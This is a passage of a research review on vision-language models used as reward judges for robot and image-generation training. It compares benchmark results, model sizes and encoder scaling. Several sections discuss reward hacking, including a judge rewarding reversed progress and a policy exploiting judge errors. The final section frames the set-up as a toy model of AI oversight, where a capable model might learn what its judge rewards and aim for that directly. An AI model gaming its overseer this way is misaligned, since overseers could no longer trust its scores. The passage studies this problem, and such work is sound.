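Baumli and colleagues published a broader test in December 2023. Their agent moved around Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, and had to find an object, lift it or put it near another one. The rewards came from frozen CLIP-type models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

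The first test of the rewards used a fixed set of recorded episodes. The reward is binary, so it can be wrongly given or wrongly withheld. Precision is the share of rewards given for goals the agent had achieved, and recall is the share of achieved goals that were rewarded. A stricter threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. Larger models offered a better trade-off between the two.

They then trained agents on rewards from different models and measured the true return on goals that the agents had not practised. The more accurate rewards produced better agents. This supports the claims that larger models give more accurate rewards and that more accurate rewards lead to better behaviour, in this case for a single agent with thousands of goals instead of one pose.

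Baumli and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about body poses, because recognizing that a robot has lifted a toy is quite different from recognizing that its forearms cross. They attribute the gain to the number of parameters in the image encoder, but they used both a convolutional encoder and a vision transformer, so size may not be the only thing that changed.

### Newer models as judges of robots

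Most recent tests use generative VLMs instead of CLIP. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of these models on videos of robots attempting tasks. The models scored each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). A person checked the correct score for each of the 2,831 episodes in the test. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the correct ones.

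| Model | Parameters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 1.607 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 1.172 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 1.137 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 1.032 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 billion | 0.903 |
| GPT-5 nano | not public | 1.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | not public | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | not public | 0.811 |
| RoboReward | 4 billion | 0.845 |
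| RoboReward | 8 billion | 0.665 |

If the five scores were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model and GPT-5 nano had larger errors.

Qwen2.5-VL improved with every increase in size, but the newer Qwen3-VL stopped improving at 8 billion parameters. The 30-billion version of Qwen3-VL is apparently a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so its failure to improve on the 8-billion version is less surprising. Model generation mattered at least as much as size, since Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters beat Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion.

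GPT-5 mini beat the full GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues used it to help write the failed examples and to discard those whose scores it rejected. But it also beat GPT-5 on the part of the test where human evaluators had scored robots' real attempts (0.862 against 1.028, where lower is better), so this advantage probably isn't the whole explanation.

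The lowest error came from RoboReward 8B, which is Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training on about 45,000 scored episodes. The extra training lowered the error by 0.227, while increasing Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters lowered it by 0.181.

Lee and colleagues also trained robots with these rewards. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. This is good evidence that more accurate reward models produce better policies, although most of the reward models were checkpoints of one model.

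They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, had an error of 0.906 in the video test, about the same as Qwen3-VL 8B before the extra training. A general-purpose VLM with that level of error may therefore be good enough for some tasks and nearly useless for others.

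### Larger models that did no better

A single error figure can hide a loss in one skill behind a gain in another. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on separate skills, using 35 tasks for two-armed robots. The table shows one gain and one loss for each of three models that came in two sizes. A perfect score is 100.

| Model and sizes | Better with size | Worse with size |
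|---|---|---|
| VLAC, 2 to 8 billion | Following forward progress: 9 to 29 | Judging errors and recoveries: 9 to 5 |
| RynnValue, 4 to 8 billion | Noticing reversed progress: 82 to 83 | Telling similar instructions apart: 56 to 46 |
| TOPReward, 8 to 32 billion | Remembering completed steps: 39 to 91 | Noticing reversed progress: 39 to 25 |

Liu and colleagues call model size an "incomplete predictor" of which judgements will improve. In the TOPReward result, for example, the larger model's score rises reliably while a robot makes progress, but it often keeps rising when the video runs backwards. A policy trained on that score could therefore be rewarded for undoing its own progress.

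The best current models still score far higher as judges than older CLIP-type ones. LIV, the small CLIP-based model whose reward had produced convincing splits, scored 8 for following forward progress and 54 for telling success from failure. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 99 and 90. This strongly supports the claim that better VLMs have fewer limits, as long as "better" covers training and design as well as size.

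GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse on videos in which a robot made a mistake and carried on without correcting it. A good judge should lower its score at the mistake and not raise it afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol got both stages right in 23.4% of these videos, close to the 25% expected from guessing each stage by coin flip.

Other tests also give mixed results. In *Robo2Process* (2026), the best of the VLMs without extra training scored 34.4% on questions about progress within a single movement, where guessing gets 33.3%. *Reward-Zero* compared CLIP's small ViT-B/32 with much slower systems in which a VLM first describes the image. CLIP recognised progress in 13 of 18 cases, and the best of the slower systems did so in 12. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) had VLMs control a robot instead of judging one. Success rose steadily from 2 to 27 billion parameters but little from 27 to 397 billion.

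Some apparent size thresholds reflect a model's ability to follow an output format rather than its visual ability. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) used models with 8 and 16 billion parameters because these were the smallest versions that reliably answered in the required format.

Nearly all these tests involve robots handling objects, and none of them measures whether a larger model is better at telling crossed arms from plain standing.

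### The same model can give a good or a bad reward

Image generation provides a supporting case from another field. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, trained an image generator with rewards from a frozen VLM. The VLM looks at a generated picture, and the program computes how probable the original prompt would be as a description of it. For a prompt c of n tokens (pieces of words) and a picture x, the reward is

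R = (1/n) Σ log p(cₜ | earlier tokens, x, q),

where q is a fixed request such as "Describe this image in detail." The reward is high if the picture makes the prompt easy to predict.

Another model compared pictures from before and after training on 2,000 prompts. The trained generator's win rate exceeded the original's by 26.8 percentage points with Qwen3-VL 32B as the judge, and by 18.3 points with the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger judge also did better on three of four public measures.

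The comparison favoured the larger judge, Qwen3-VL 32B, because it had written the training prompts. Liu and colleagues recommend using the same VLM to write the prompts and judge the pictures. A fairer test would pair each judge with prompts it wrote, or use prompts written by people.

When the reward was a score requested directly from the 32-billion-parameter model, the generator did slightly worse than before training, by 3.3 points. The model often gave the same score to every picture made from one prompt, which left the generator nothing to learn from. The method of obtaining the score therefore mattered more than a fourfold change in model size.

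*TOPReward* (2026) reports the same pattern for robots. With one 8-billion-parameter VLM, Molmo2, an existing method that prompts the model for progress estimates produced almost no useful signal, while a method based on the model's token probabilities produced a useful one. The cosine similarity used for the humanoid is likewise only one way to get a score from CLIP, so crossed arms could fail because of that choice even if the pose is represented in the image encoder's output.

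### Growing the image encoder or the language model

Most of a generative VLM's parameters are usually in its language model, so the VLM can grow tenfold without any change to its image encoder.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bigger Encoders Always Better in Vision Large Models?*, varied the image encoder and the language model separately. They connected each of four OpenCLIP image encoders to a language model and trained only the connection, using up to 10 million captioned pictures. The table shows the loss in predicting captions after training on the largest set from their main source of pictures (lower is better).

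| Image encoder | Parameters | Loss with a 7-billion language model | Loss with a 13-billion language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 86 million | 2.023 | 1.937 |
| ViT-L-14 | 304 million | 1.932 | 1.839 |
| ViT-H-14 | 632 million | 1.886 | 1.814 |
| ViT-g-14 | 1,010 million | 1.909 | 1.820 |

Larger encoders helped up to ViT-H-14, the size that failed to teach kneeling. ViT-g-14, the next size up, which was missing from the kneeling comparison, did slightly worse. On pictures from a second source, it was behind ViT-H-14 at all ten training-set sizes in the paper's table, although the text contradicts this. ViT-g-14 is barely better than ViT-H-14 on ImageNet (78.4% against 78.0%), so the extra parameters seem to have helped very little.

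The larger language model lowered the loss in every pairing. A larger language model predicts captions better even if it learns nothing more from the images, so the lower loss doesn't show that it made better use of them.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the language model instead of the image encoder. It connected one encoder of about 400 million parameters to language models with 4 to 743 billion parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, scores rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion, then fell to 43.4% at 32 billion. The 743-billion model scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them.

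The single-image part of BLINK, a visual perception test, is closer to what a pose reward has to measure. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% on it and the 743-billion-parameter model scored 50.9%, compared with 41.9% for guessing. The two models were trained and run under different settings, so the small difference means little, but a language model 23 times as large brought no visible gain in perception.

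Measurements inside the largest model also suggest that most of the visual processing happened before the language model. The signal entering the language model already separated an object from its background almost as well as any of the 78 layers that followed.

A VLM's total size could therefore be quite a misleading guide to how well it judges poses. The 400-million-parameter encoder in this experiment is less than a quarter the size of ViT-bigG-14's. The whole system is hundreds of times larger than ViT-bigG-14 but could still be worse at recognizing the position of a robot's arms.

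A larger language model should help more with long or unusual instructions. This may be why the larger judge did better in the image-generation test, where the prompts were typically 200 words or longer. The humanoid prompts, however, are at most a dozen words long.

Extra training can also help a system use details that its encoder already captures. Training on 1,000 examples of matching points between two pictures raised the 743-billion-parameter system's score on that kind of question from 26.2% to 56.4%, although its encoder and language model stayed frozen. For crossed arms, a little training on posed frames may help more than a larger model.

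### What a stronger learner could find

Optimization pressure is how strongly training searches for high scores, including mistaken ones such as the odd pose's score in the earlier example. It increases with longer training and better algorithms.

In preliminary runs, the 2023 team saw apparent reward hacking disappear with larger CLIP models, but they gave no numbers for these runs and left robustness to optimization pressure for future work. Baumli and colleagues report no reward hacking, but only within their training budget. Neither result shows what would happen with a stronger learner.

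Suppose kneeling scores 0.280, and the scores of the wrong poses the robot could hold are normally distributed with a mean of 0.260 and a standard deviation of 0.005. A wrong pose must then score more than four standard deviations above the mean to beat kneeling, and about one in 32,000 does. If a larger encoder reduced the standard deviation to 0.004, the threshold would be five standard deviations, and only one wrong pose in 3.5 million would beat kneeling.

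| Wrong poses tried | Expected to beat kneeling, smaller encoder | Expected to beat kneeling, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 32 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 3,200 | 29 |

The larger encoder appears to solve the problem when the learner tries a million poses, but the problem returns when it tries 100 million. Real errors won't follow a bell curve this neatly. A learning algorithm also moves towards higher scores rather than trying poses at random, so it could reach a rare pose much sooner than random sampling would, or never reach it if all the poses around it score badly.

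The learner in 2023 was probably not very strong, since its robots often lost reward by falling over. A learner that can't fully exploit a correct reward may also fail to exploit many of the errors in a flawed one.

The later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Luo and colleagues replaced SAC with TQC, which they found performed better, and used it with the ViT-H-14 reward on humanoid tasks. Some scores collapsed, but the encoder, the tasks and the rest of the reward also differed, so the stronger algorithm may not be the cause.

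*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to a direct test, though it trains multimodal language models rather than simulated bodies. It varied the task, reward, algorithm and model size, and found that larger models hacked the reward less but still did so. The models that varied in size seem to be the learners, so this does not show the effect of a larger reward model. The paper compares behaviour before and after reinforcement learning and counts failures that earn reward only after training, a method that would suit the humanoid.

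Several recent papers describe errors that a stronger learner could exploit. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot arm that had toppled over beside a closed drawer. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three robot reward models, one of them built on GPT-5, on pairs of attempts that people had ranked. The models chose the better attempt 72% to 77% of the time when the robot only had to pick up and place an object, but 52% to 62% of the time when it had to use a tool, compared with 50% for random guessing.

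Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contains few failures. Showing the GPT-5 judge videos of real robot failures brought its rankings closer to people's. They also warn of a widening gap between what robots can do and what reward models can judge. If they are right, larger VLMs might improve steadily but still fall behind the policies that learn from them. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) makes the related argument that stronger learning algorithms may simply exploit an unreliable reward more effectively.

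### What a sentence leaves out

Rocamonde and colleagues point out that a better VLM will not help if the sentence contains too little information about what the person wants. The kneeling prompt is a small example, because it leaves out the rater's requirement that both knees touch the floor.

A reward can be wrong because the VLM judges poorly or because the instruction is incomplete, and the two are easy to confuse. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, a robot was instructed to put down a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three reward models kept giving it high scores. The instruction was clear, so a better model could have got it right. In another example, a robot had to pour nuts onto a plate and spilled some beside it. Even without an instruction not to spill, most people would assume the robot shouldn't, and a good VLM might too, but it can't infer every unstated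 wish.

Rocamonde and colleagues expect the risk to grow as tasks become more complex and harder to fit into one prompt. They advise specifying such tasks in several steps, for example with a VLM that can discuss them with the user. Unlike CLIP, such a model could be used to check with the user, before training starts, whether one knee is enough.

They also call independent monitoring "crucial" in practice. The monitoring should not rely on the VLM that supplied the reward, since that model would probably repeat its mistakes. For poses, it is enough for a person to watch a few videos.

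Two later methods need a little more human input than the single sentence used in the 2023 approach, but far less than rating every attempt by hand. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) rewrites the instruction before training so that the VLM's judgements of success fit a small set of demonstrations. In *CLIFT* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, a VLM proposes several possible rewards, and people's choices between pairs of attempts determine which one is used. *CLIFT* describes rewards from a VLM alone as biased towards surface progress.

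### A small model of AI oversight

The 2023 team called their set-up a "toy model" for oversight schemes such as Constitutional AI, in which a language model evaluates another model's answers against a short list of written principles. This takes far less human effort than rating the answers one by one. The team pointed out that most research on such schemes used only language, and they hoped to use the humanoid to look at the same problem in a different way.

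In this toy version of oversight, CLIP is the overseer, the policy is the model being overseen, and the prompt serves as the written principles. Researchers can easily catch the overseer's mistakes because anyone can see whether the robot is kneeling. Mistakes are much harder to catch when the task is a long proof or a large piece of software.

The humanoid's policy is also much simpler than the systems that such schemes would have to oversee. It is a small network with no information about CLIP, so it can find CLIP's mistakes only by trial and error. A capable language model might work out what its judge rewards and aim for that directly. Good results with the humanoid would therefore be only weak evidence that oversight works for more capable systems, while failures would be more worrying.

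The team also saw a use for failures. If a VLM reward produced a policy that pursued the wrong goal, researchers could study that policy as a "model organism", a simple case of a problem they expect in more powerful systems.

"Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" lists robustness to optimization pressure as the first major open question, including how it depends on the size of the overseer and the strength of the learner. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this on the humanoid. Researchers would need to train the robot with several encoders, several learning algorithms and much longer runs, and have people rate saved copies of each policy along the way. Reward hacking would show up as a CLIP score that keeps rising while the human ratings fall.
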